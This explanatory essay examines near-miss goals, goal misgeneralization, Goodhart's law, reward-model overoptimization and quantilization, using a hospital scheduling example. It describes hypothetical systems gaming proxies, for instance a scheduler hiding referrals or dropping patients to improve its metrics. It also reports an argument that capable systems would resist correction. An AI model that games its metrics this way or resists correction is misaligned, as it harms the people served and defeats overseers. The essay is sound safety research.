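# Limiting optimization strength when near-miss goals cannot be ruled out

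## What are near-miss goals, and why consider limiting optimization instead of ruling them out?

Developers usually train an AI system instead of writing its goal into code. They let the system act, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A successfully trained system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, which is called its learned goal. The developers hope that this matches the intended goal, which is the one they want the system to pursue, but they cannot check this directly. They can only watch what the system does, and the same behaviour can serve many goals. A near-miss goal recommends nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

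Developers can respond by testing until they have excluded every wrong goal, or they can accept that some wrong goals will survive the tests and limit how hard the system pursues its goal or how far it departs from familiar behaviour. The first reason to consider such limits is that the testing may never be complete.

### A hospital scheduler

Imagine a hospital that trains a system to schedule outpatient appointments. Each week the system proposes a timetable, staff carry it out, and the system earns a higher score the fewer days patients spend between referral and appointment. After some months it has become good at this. It refills cancelled slots within the hour, groups short consultations together and sends patients to a second clinic that has free afternoons. The average wait drops from 60 days to 45. What has the system learned to pursue? At least three answers fit:

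- shorten real waits, the days that patients actually spend waiting (the intended goal);
- shorten recorded waits, the days between a referral's entry in the hospital database and the appointment;
- shorten the list, the number of names still waiting.

The goals all fit because staff entered every referral on the day it arrived, so recorded waits matched real ones, and removed a name only after a doctor had seen the patient. With a steady flow of referrals, a list three-quarters as long then meant waits about three-quarters as long. The goals diverge when staff don't follow these practices. If a referral sits in an inbox for three weeks before anyone enters it, the recorded wait is three weeks shorter than the real one. If the hospital removes everyone who misses a phone call, the list shrinks, but the people removed get no treatment.

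The hospital may have caused the problem by computing the score from its database, which rewarded the system for shortening recorded waits. Researchers call this goal misspecification. If the hospital had instead phoned every patient and scored the system on true waits, the system could still have learned to shorten recorded waits, since doing so earned full marks throughout training. This is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that a system with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while behaving badly, whereas a misgeneralizing system scores poorly on a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*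 (2025) adds that both faults can occur together. The distinction helps the hospital little during training, because the weekly results look the same either way.

### Why the evidence leaves several goals standing

A claim about which goal a system has learned is a goal hypothesis, and developers test it against behaviour. Langosco and colleagues write the inference as a use of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

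P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given what the system did, is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of that behaviour under the goal. If "shorten real waits" and "shorten recorded waits" make the behaviour in every training week equally probable, the odds between them stay the same however many such weeks we observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar general lemma: if the training environment leaves open which of several goals is the intended one, the agent may learn a wrong one.

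Experiments with game-playing agents support this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels, where the true goal and a proxy (a stand-in for the intended goal) call for different moves, from levels where they call for the same ones. In two of its three games, every training method did well on the non-distinguishing levels, whatever the mix of levels in training. Even agents that pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels did well on the others, so a high score there did not show which goal an agent had learned.

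Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. If the hospital doubled every reward, each timetable would keep its rank and the system would act the same everywhere. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability in their 2016 work on inferring rewards from behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues draw on. They contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, where some situations would separate two goals but nobody has observed the system in one. Near-miss goals are of the experimental kind, so in principle someone could run an experiment that separates them from the intended goal.

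Suppose hospital staff deliberately enter a batch of referrals three weeks late and watch whether the system books those patients by the date on the letter or the date of entry. If it uses the date on the letter, the test rules out the plain goal "shorten recorded waits", but not "shorten recorded waits, except where a letter shows an earlier date". Nor does it rule out "shorten real waits for patients in the database", which neglects anyone whose referral nobody entered, or "shorten real waits for first appointments", which lets waits for follow-up visits grow. The hospital can test each of these too, but each test will leave variants that agree with the intended goal on everything tested so far.

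Suppose 40 kinds of situation never came up in training, and in each of them a goal could favour either of two actions. Then 2⁴⁰ goals, about 1.1 trillion, fit the training record equally well. A clean test of one kind of situation halves that number. Forty such tests, one for each kind, would leave a single goal, but someone would have to list all 40 kinds in advance, and a hospital cannot list everything that might happen to it.

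The count overstates the problem in one way, because training does not pick a goal at random from the trillion. Learning algorithms have inductive biases, which make them favour some solutions over others, and Langosco and colleagues think that whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on these biases. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, yet it went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. A trillion rivals would hardly matter if the biases favoured the intended goal, but Langosco and colleagues expect them often to favour a proxy, which may rest on simpler features or yield reward more often along the way. For example, the scheduler can read a recorded wait from a database column but would have to infer a real wait.

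### When circumstances change: CoinRun

The standard demonstration of a learned near-miss goal uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates as many levels as needed, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

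Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The trained agent got through the levels as skilfully as before, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

The success rate alone would have hidden this by suggesting partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% simply because the coin often lies on the way. The small gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

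The agent's new behaviour fitted the goal "move right", but the agent could also have been heading for the end wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and so guides training, had picked up a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Langosco and colleagues allow that other goals might also explain the agent's behaviour.

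Attempts to rule out the near-miss goal have had some success here, which is a reason to test. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became far better at pursuing it. In the 2023 experiment, an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward information turned back for coins in places where the standard agent stayed stuck. But both remedies require someone to supply levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end. A little variety is also not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, they varied the cheese's position within progressively larger regions of the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

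When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent behaved as it had in training and did not optimize any harder.

### When pursuit becomes extreme

The scheduler can go wrong even if the hospital, patients, doctors and forms stay the same. This can happen if the system gets better at finding timetables or simply searches for longer. While it is choosing among plans that cut the average wait from 60 days to about 45, all three goals rank the plans in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the system has. But if it looks for a plan with an average recorded wait of five days, rearranging clinics won't be enough, because the hospital has too few doctors. The only plans that score so well hold referrals outside the database until a slot comes free. In the same way, stronger search would lead a system with the goal of the shortest possible list to remove people from it.

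This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the intended goal once someone optimizes it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday cases, such as a university department that counts publications as a stand-in for good research and ends up flooding journals with variations of one paper. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the variety that matters for the scheduler, which they call extremal Goodhart: optimization pushes a system out of the range in which proxy and goal go together, into options that behave quite differently. They find it especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of it. A hospital that watched its scheduler closely for a year while waits fell to 45 days could see nothing wrong, because nothing would yet be wrong. (How soon the proxy and the goal part, and how badly, depends on the mathematics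 of the case.)

A near-miss goal can lead to different behaviour from the intended goal because circumstances change around the system, as in CoinRun, or because the system pursues the goal to an extreme. Both can happen together, since a scheduler that chooses extreme plans will soon change its hospital into an unfamiliar one. A limit on optimization constrains the system's own choices, so it may prevent extreme pursuit. It would do little in CoinRun, where an agent held close to its training behaviour would still run past the coin unless the limit also made it stop when a level looked strange.

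### The argument for limits

Optimization strength is how narrowly a system concentrates its choices on the highest-scoring options, relative to a base distribution. The base distribution is a trusted spread of actions or policies. For the hospital, it might be 1,000 weekly timetables that its clerks have drawn up over the years. A system that picks one of these at random does not optimize at all. Picking at random from the 100 that score best is some optimization, and picking from the best ten is more.

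A common way to put a number on the departure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), an average measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each option, take the probability that the system chooses it, divide by its probability under the base distribution, and take the logarithm; then average over the choices the system makes:

KL = Σ P(option) × log₂ [ P(option) / B(option) ]

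Here P is the system's distribution and B is the base. A system that behaves just like the clerks has a divergence of zero. One that picks evenly from the best 100 timetables makes each of them ten times as likely as the clerks did, so its divergence is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it picks evenly from the best ten, the factor is 100 and the divergence is about 6.6 bits. If the system gives any probability to a timetable that the clerks would never draw up, the divergence is infinite. Developers also use this divergence as a penalty in training, to keep a model close to a reference model.

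Researchers have proposed three main kinds of limits. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal until the result is good enough, then stopping. For example, a scheduler might stop once waits are under 45 days instead of searching for a way to reach five. Quantilization means ranking options by a score, then sampling from the top fraction *q* in proportion to the base distribution. Staying within the training distribution means keeping the system to situations and actions like those it encountered in training, for example by penalizing KL divergence from that distribution.

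Quantilization is the most precisely defined of these approaches. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, motivates it with the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

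Behind all three lies an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. The goals that survive training and testing, the intended goal among them, recommend nearly the same behaviour over a familiar region of situations and actions.
2. A limit on optimization keeps the system inside that region, whichever of the surviving goals it has.
3. So the system behaves nearly as the intended goal recommends, whichever goal it has.
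4. So developers need not tell the surviving goals apart.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimizing too hard leads away from typical outputs. This argument is attractive because it changes what developers have to know. The hospital needs to know that timetables like those its clerks draw up shorten real waits when they shorten recorded ones, and it can check that by phoning a sample of patients. It no longer needs to find out its scheduler's ultimate goal.

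Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because a familiar region can contain bad behaviour. For example, three of the clerks' 1,000 timetables might have got their good figures by leaving referrals in an inbox until after the end of a quarter. Those three would score very well on recorded waits, so all of them could be among the ten best. A system that picks at random from those ten would then choose one of the three 30% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the clerks. Taylor's theorem bounds how much harm this kind of concentration can do on average. The premise also assumes that the intended goal is still among the survivors, which a long record of good behaviour does not prove. If every surviving goal misses the same thing, their agreement does not show that the behaviour is good.

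Premise 2 requires a limit that holds whatever the system is trying to do. Such a limit is easy to arrange when a simple program ranks a list of timetables and draws one at random. It is much less clear how to arrange one when the search happens inside a trained network, where the learned goal may influence which plans the network generates. The premise also assumes that the familiar region stays the same. If the hospital changes its database so that referrals arrive in monthly batches, a timetable that the clerks would have been proud of last year can leave patients waiting for weeks that the records don't show.

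## How far can a near-miss goal be optimized before it does harm?

The argument for limits depends on near-miss goals agreeing with the intended goal until a system pushes them to an extreme. How far a system can push before that happens depends on the gap between the goals, so it helps to write the gap down. For any option the system might choose, let

U = V + error

V is the option's value by the intended goal, and U is its score on the proxy, here the near-miss goal. For the hospital's scheduler, V could be the number of days a timetable cuts from real waits, and U the number it cuts from recorded waits. The error is then the number of days cut from the records but not from real waits. A system that optimizes U will find timetables with high U, and the hospital wants to know what V to expect from them.

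### When errors are mild

In the mildest case, value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that across the timetables the scheduler could propose, real savings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 days, and errors vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The variances are the squares of these, 16 and 4. A timetable with a recorded saving of u days then has

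expected V = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error)) = u × 16/20 = 0.8u

Real savings account for four-fifths of the variation in the records, so on average they account for four-fifths of any unusually good record. (If the averages are not zero, the formula applies to departures from them.) The best of 1,000 randomly drawn timetables will have an average recorded saving of about 14.5 days and a real saving of about 11.6. For the best of a million, the figures are about 21.7 and 17.4. Every recorded gain is larger than the real one, but a harder search always gives patients shorter waits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it holds approximately for errors that are not normal but stay within narrow bounds.

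David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this shortfall regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Their taxonomy also includes extremal Goodhart, which would lead the scheduler to its five-day plans. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the other two variants. In causal Goodhart, the proxy does not bring the goal about, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant think the regressional kind is the easiest to beat, because a system that knows the variances can discount every score. In the hospital, it would multiply each score by 0.8, which leaves the timetables in the same order, so it would still choose the same one. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.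 A correction worked out on ordinary timetables will work for other ordinary ones, but may be useless for a timetable unlike any of them.

If every near-miss goal had errors like these, developers would have little reason to limit optimization at all.

### When a few errors are huge

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 possible timetables, whose real savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, with an average of 5. The recorded saving is correct for 99,900 of them. For the other 100, a clerical error adds 50 days to the recorded saving, but their real savings are spread the same way as the rest. If the scheduler picks at random from the top 10% by recorded saving, patients gain about 9.5 days on average. If it picks from the top 3%, they gain 9.7. But the 100 faulty timetables rank above all the others, so they make up half of the top 0.2%, where the average gain falls to 7.5 days. They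 make up all of the top 0.1%, where the average gain is 5 days, the same as picking at random from all 100,000.

The hundred faulty timetables illustrate a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that much of what happens to the goal depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis but changes some of the names, so the two papers are easy to misread when compared. The table gives four cases in which value and error are independent.

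| Value | Error | Expected value as selection tightens | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising | None | None |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang look mainly at the correlation between score and value among the top options, and they call Goodhart's law strong when that correlation is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases in which the expected value falls to its minimum. They call the normal case benign because the top options keep getting better even as the correlation between their scores and values shrinks to zero.

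The rows differ in how far errors above a given threshold exceed it on average. With a normal distribution, this average excess shrinks as the threshold rises, and with an exponential distribution it stays the same. With a power law, whose density falls as 1/x^β, it grows in proportion to the threshold and equals x/(β − 2) for a threshold of x. If β is 4, errors above 10 days exceed 10 by an average of 5, and errors above 40 exceed 40 by an average of 20.

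That growth can reverse the ranking, so that among the timetables at the top of the list, the worse ones tend to have higher recorded savings. To reach a recorded saving of at least 40 days, a timetable that really saves 10 days needs an error of at least 30. It will exceed that minimum by 15 on average, for an average recorded saving of 55 days. A timetable that saves nothing needs an error of at least 40 and will exceed that by 20 on average, for an average recorded saving of 60 days.

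Optimization can also start to do harm well before it becomes extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors is to select a fraction of the options no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, that means taking at least the top 49%. A correlation of 0.99 allows the top 14%, and taking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Under their normal model, by contrast, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. A hospital that knew only the correlation could not tell which limit applied.

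The rule is cautious. In the hospital with 100 faulty timetables, the correlation is about 0.88, and the rule would have the scheduler stop at the top 55%, although the best fraction is about 3%. The value's tail matters too. In one example, value and error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, but the harm appears only when selection reaches about one option in four million. If the error is log-normal, a distribution between the normal and the power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results suggest that the expected value rises, falls and rises again, though they are unsure how far to trust the computation.

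### When the error depends on the value

All of this assumed that the size of an error is unrelated to how good the option is. In a hospital the two are probably related, since a timetable that neglects patients is more likely to produce odd records than one that looks after them.

If both quantities are normal, dependence changes little. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the factor 0.8 becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(error) + 2c)

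where c is the covariance between value and error, which is positive when they tend to be high together. With c = 4 the factor drops to 0.71, and with c = −4 it rises to 1. It stays positive as long as value varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, and runs strongly against value, the factor can turn negative, but then the proxy misleads from the very first step. The hospital would see waits getting longer straight away, and would not have a year of good results before the trouble.

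The harm is worse when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on an option's true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of value, but the expected value falls without limit as selection tightens. The tail of the error is heavier for worse options, so extreme scores come mostly from terrible ones. Checking the error's average and spread would not reveal the problem, even if good and bad options were checked separately.

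In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, value cannot go below zero, and large errors go with low values. As the required score m rises, the expected value shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. The expected value falls faster with a thinner tail because, in this example, an error of a given size then goes with a lower value. So it isn't safe to assume that thin-tailed errors are always less dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cite earlier work in which KL penalties fail when reward is heavy-tailed.

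These constructed cases show what can happen, but not how often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy tails in practice because an algorithm that changes its surroundings also changes the data it later receives, and such feedback loops are known to generate power laws. They illustrate this with a simulated user whose declared taste drifts towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has already shown. A developer tests 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a model that underestimates the drift. The test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the scores under the true drift. The version with the highest test score gets 61,099 on the test but only 986 under the true drift, where other versions reach 56,539. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, so simple a model is not compelling evidence, but it does show that the failure can occur without malice or a badly wrong test.

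Limited resources are another reason why error and value would be linked. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with scarce resources, a person who cares about several of its attributes, and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the intuition behind this result, which is that once a system makes the best possible use of resources, leaving anything out of its goal can end in catastrophe.

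The scheduler offers a simple version. One of its possible near-miss goals was to shorten real waits for first appointments, which neglects follow-up visits. Suppose the clinic has 100 hours of doctors' time to divide between the two, and that each doubling of the hours for either kind of visit is worth one point to patients, so that

value = log₂(first-appointment hours) + log₂(follow-up hours)

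If the clinic starts with 20 hours for first appointments and 80 for follow-ups, the value is 10.6. Moving hours to first appointments raises the value to 11.3 at an even split. The value then falls to 10.6 with 80 hours for first appointments and 20 for follow-ups, and to 6.6 with 99 and 1. It drops by another point each time the remaining follow-up hours halve. The scheduler's own score rises throughout. The fall in value doesn't depend on noise or a freak timetable. The proxy and the goal agree while the split can still be improved, but after that the scheduler can raise its score only by cutting follow-ups, which its goal omits, at a net loss to the clinic.

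Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two changes that lead to better outcomes: letting the objective refer to the full state of the world, and letting the person revise the objective as time goes on. The first amounts to removing the omission. The second requires someone to notice in time that follow-ups are suffering. (Researchers disagree about how much value a small goal error loses, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a slight one leads to severe misalignment.)

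### Measuring the turning point in language models

If a turning point exists, developers might be able to find it by experiment and stop short of it. Gao and colleagues tried this with language models in 2022. Developers commonly train such models by having people compare pairs of answers. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Checking real human judgement at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized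 language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score rose at first and later fell under both. To measure how far each had gone, the researchers used the KL divergence from the starting model, in units called nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 5.9 nats. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

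- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

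The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, which made peak gold scores predictable for proxies of different sizes. Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered little; models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe under one method cannot be used to set a limit for the other.

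Independent normal errors cannot explain this fall in the gold score, because under them the score would have kept rising forever. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

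*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits some newer methods, which train a language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts on the answers stood in for the gold score, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. A correction meant to stop the models from favouring long answers did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

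Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of all possible answers suits a given question, and the model may depart from its starting point by K nats, then the gain in true reward is at most

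σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two terms are separate ceilings. The first limits the gain from moving away from the starting model. If that model does not depend on the rewards, moving K nats from it improves the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are suitable, and the best of 2pM normal draws is at most roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. In practice, the divergence budget K should grow in proportion to log(pM). The data ceiling rises very slowly, and if every answer is suitable, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

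To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which is correct, while curves in √M and M accounted for only 80.3% and 57.1%. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) also fit better than log M. Randomly flipping a third of the labels made the fit looser but did not change the curve's shape.

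This result comes closest so far to a turning point that developers could calculate from what they know before they start optimizing. However, the formula only bounds the gain. It gives the distance at which further optimization stops helping, but doesn't estimate the damage from continuing. It also assumes normally distributed rewards, which excludes the heavy tails that do the most harm. The experiments share a limitation with those of 2022. Both teams could see the peak because they had a gold score, but the gold model is only a stand-in for what people want, and Gao and colleagues list this gap as the main limitation of their work.

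### Stopping before the fall

A developer without a gold score would need another way to tell when to stop optimizing. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive one from geometry.

Let x be the number of free clinic slots that the scheduler fills and y the number of referrals it holds back in an inbox. Suppose the recorded improvement in waiting times is 2x + y and the real improvement is 2x − y. A training method that always moves in the direction of fastest recorded gain will raise x by two units for each unit of y. Each such move adds 5 to the recorded improvement and 3 to the real one. Once the free slots run out, only y can grow, and each further unit adds 1 to the recorded improvement and subtracts 1 from the real one. Further optimization then makes waits longer, even though neither the proxy nor the goal has changed.

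Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever an agent has a finite number of situations and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward corresponds to a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, pursuing the proxy helps at first. Each time training reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the true reward may then begin to fall. The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards and as training continues.

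"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments on small problems such as grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds, with proxies made by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes. That figure depends on the choice of problems and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real training runs go wrong.

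The early-stopping rule relies on proxy gains slowing when training reaches a constraint. In the hospital, the recorded improvement grows by √5, or about 2.24, per unit of movement while slots are free, and by 1 after they run out. The rule is to stop when this rate falls below 2.24 × sin θ, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Setting θ to the true angle, about 53 degrees, gives a threshold of 1.79, so the scheduler would stop when the slots run out. But if the hospital had wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.77, and the scheduler would have kept holding back referrals.

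With a correct bound, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of problem. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, even if most of the others would still be rising. If the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward where a developer can afford them.

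### Can developers know enough to stop in time?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI, nobody can know in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. They identify two sources of error. First, a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because its network cannot represent every function, its data are finite and its training stops short of the best solution. Second, the objective is always misspecified, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down as a formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the harm from strong optimization depends on the tail of the combined error's distribution. That tail is unknown, because the error is the difference between the objective and a goal that nobody can write down.

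Maier and colleagues next argue that the worse case is the one to expect from general-purpose systems. Such a system can affect many aspects of the world, but its objective constrains few of them, so the error can grow in many directions. They conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default. They add that capable systems would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and that a loss of control could not be reversed. On this view, developers need a principled limit on training itself, because they can't simply optimize until something goes wrong and then step back. Maier and colleagues mention two such limits: stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

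The argument supports the claim that we don't know where optimization becomes harmful better than it supports the claim that harm is the default. Not knowing the tail of an error is no evidence that the tail is heavy, and the theorems cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. The number of unconstrained directions is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show how large the errors in those directions are. Their proposed remedy, a safety margin, also faces the difficulty they raise, because nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough without knowing where the turning point lies.

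The argument does not refute the early-stopping rule either, because that rule is conditional. Karwowski and colleagues assume that a developer can put an upper bound on the angle between proxy and goal, and that the problem is small enough, or the approximations good enough, to measure how far each training step moves the policy. Gao and colleagues assume a gold score, and Aouad and colleagues assume normal rewards. Maier and colleagues assume that developers of general-purpose systems have no such knowledge, and that the first serious failure may be the last. Developers can find the turning point by watching for it if they can measure the true outcome and can undo the damage when that outcome starts to worsen. The dispute is about systems for which one of those conditions fails.

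Even the hospital, which can phone its patients, could miss the faulty timetables. Suppose it tries out 500 timetables chosen at random from the 100,000 and compares the records with what patients report. There is a 61% chance that the sample includes none of the 100 faulty timetables. The records would then match the patients' reports, and the hospital might set θ at zero and let the scheduler search for the single best timetable, which would be a faulty one. The calls provide good evidence that faulty timetables are rare among ordinary ones, but no evidence about the timetables at the top of the list.

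## What does quantilization guarantee when the goal is uncertain?

A quantilizer can make good use of evidence about ordinary timetables, such as what the hospital learns from its phone calls, because it never picks a timetable much more often than the clerks would draw it up.

### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer ranks options by a score and takes them from the top until their combined probability under a base distribution B reaches q. It then samples one of these options, each with probability B(option)/q. With the clerks' 1,000 timetables and q = 0.01, each of the ten best has a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.001 when the clerks choose.

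The last option included may get less than its base probability divided by q. If q is 0.1 and the two best options have base probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the best gets 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the second gets the remaining 0.5 rather than 0.10/0.1 = 1. Taylor's definition orders options with equal scores arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) contains a version that instead shares the leftover probability among all the options tied at the cut-off. With q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an optimizer that picks the best option the base distribution can produce.

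Now let cost(a) be the harm that option a does by the standard of the intended goal. It measures how much worse the option leaves things than doing nothing would, and it is zero if the option leaves them no worse. Since no option becomes more than 1/q times likelier than under B, we can multiply each option's probability by its cost and add up:

Σ Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ [B(a)/q] × cost(a) = (1/q) × Σ B(a) × cost(a)

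The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution, which completes the proof. If a timetable from the clerks has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. When the only possible harm is a disaster with a cost of 1, these expected costs are the probabilities of disaster. So if 1 in 1,000 of the clerks' timetables leads to disaster, at most 1 in 10 of the quantilizer's will. At q = 0.001, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

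The worst case can happen. If all three of the clerks' timetables that held back referrals are among the ten best, each becomes 100 times as likely, the largest increase the bound allows.

Taylor also proved that no strategy gets a higher average score than a quantilizer while keeping its expected cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the costs turn out to be. All the harm might lie in a single option, so a strategy can guarantee that limit only if it picks each option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The highest-scoring strategy then picks the best options as often as this ceiling allows and never picks the others. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* treats this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work, since developers already had other ways of keeping a system near a safe policy.

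A KL penalty limits the average log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the base probabilities, while quantilization limits the largest ratio. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* compares the two. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the largest ratio becomes a quantilizer. With a KL penalty of weight γ, the agent multiplies each base probability by e^(score/γ) and rescales, so the ratio for an option with an enormous score can far exceed any ceiling chosen beforehand.

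### One bound for every goal

The proof doesn't depend on the score. The scheduler could rank timetables by recorded waits, by the length of the list, in alphabetical order or by how much they hurt patients. Each ranking gives a different quantilizer, but the proof holds for all of them because it requires only that they stay under the same ceiling.

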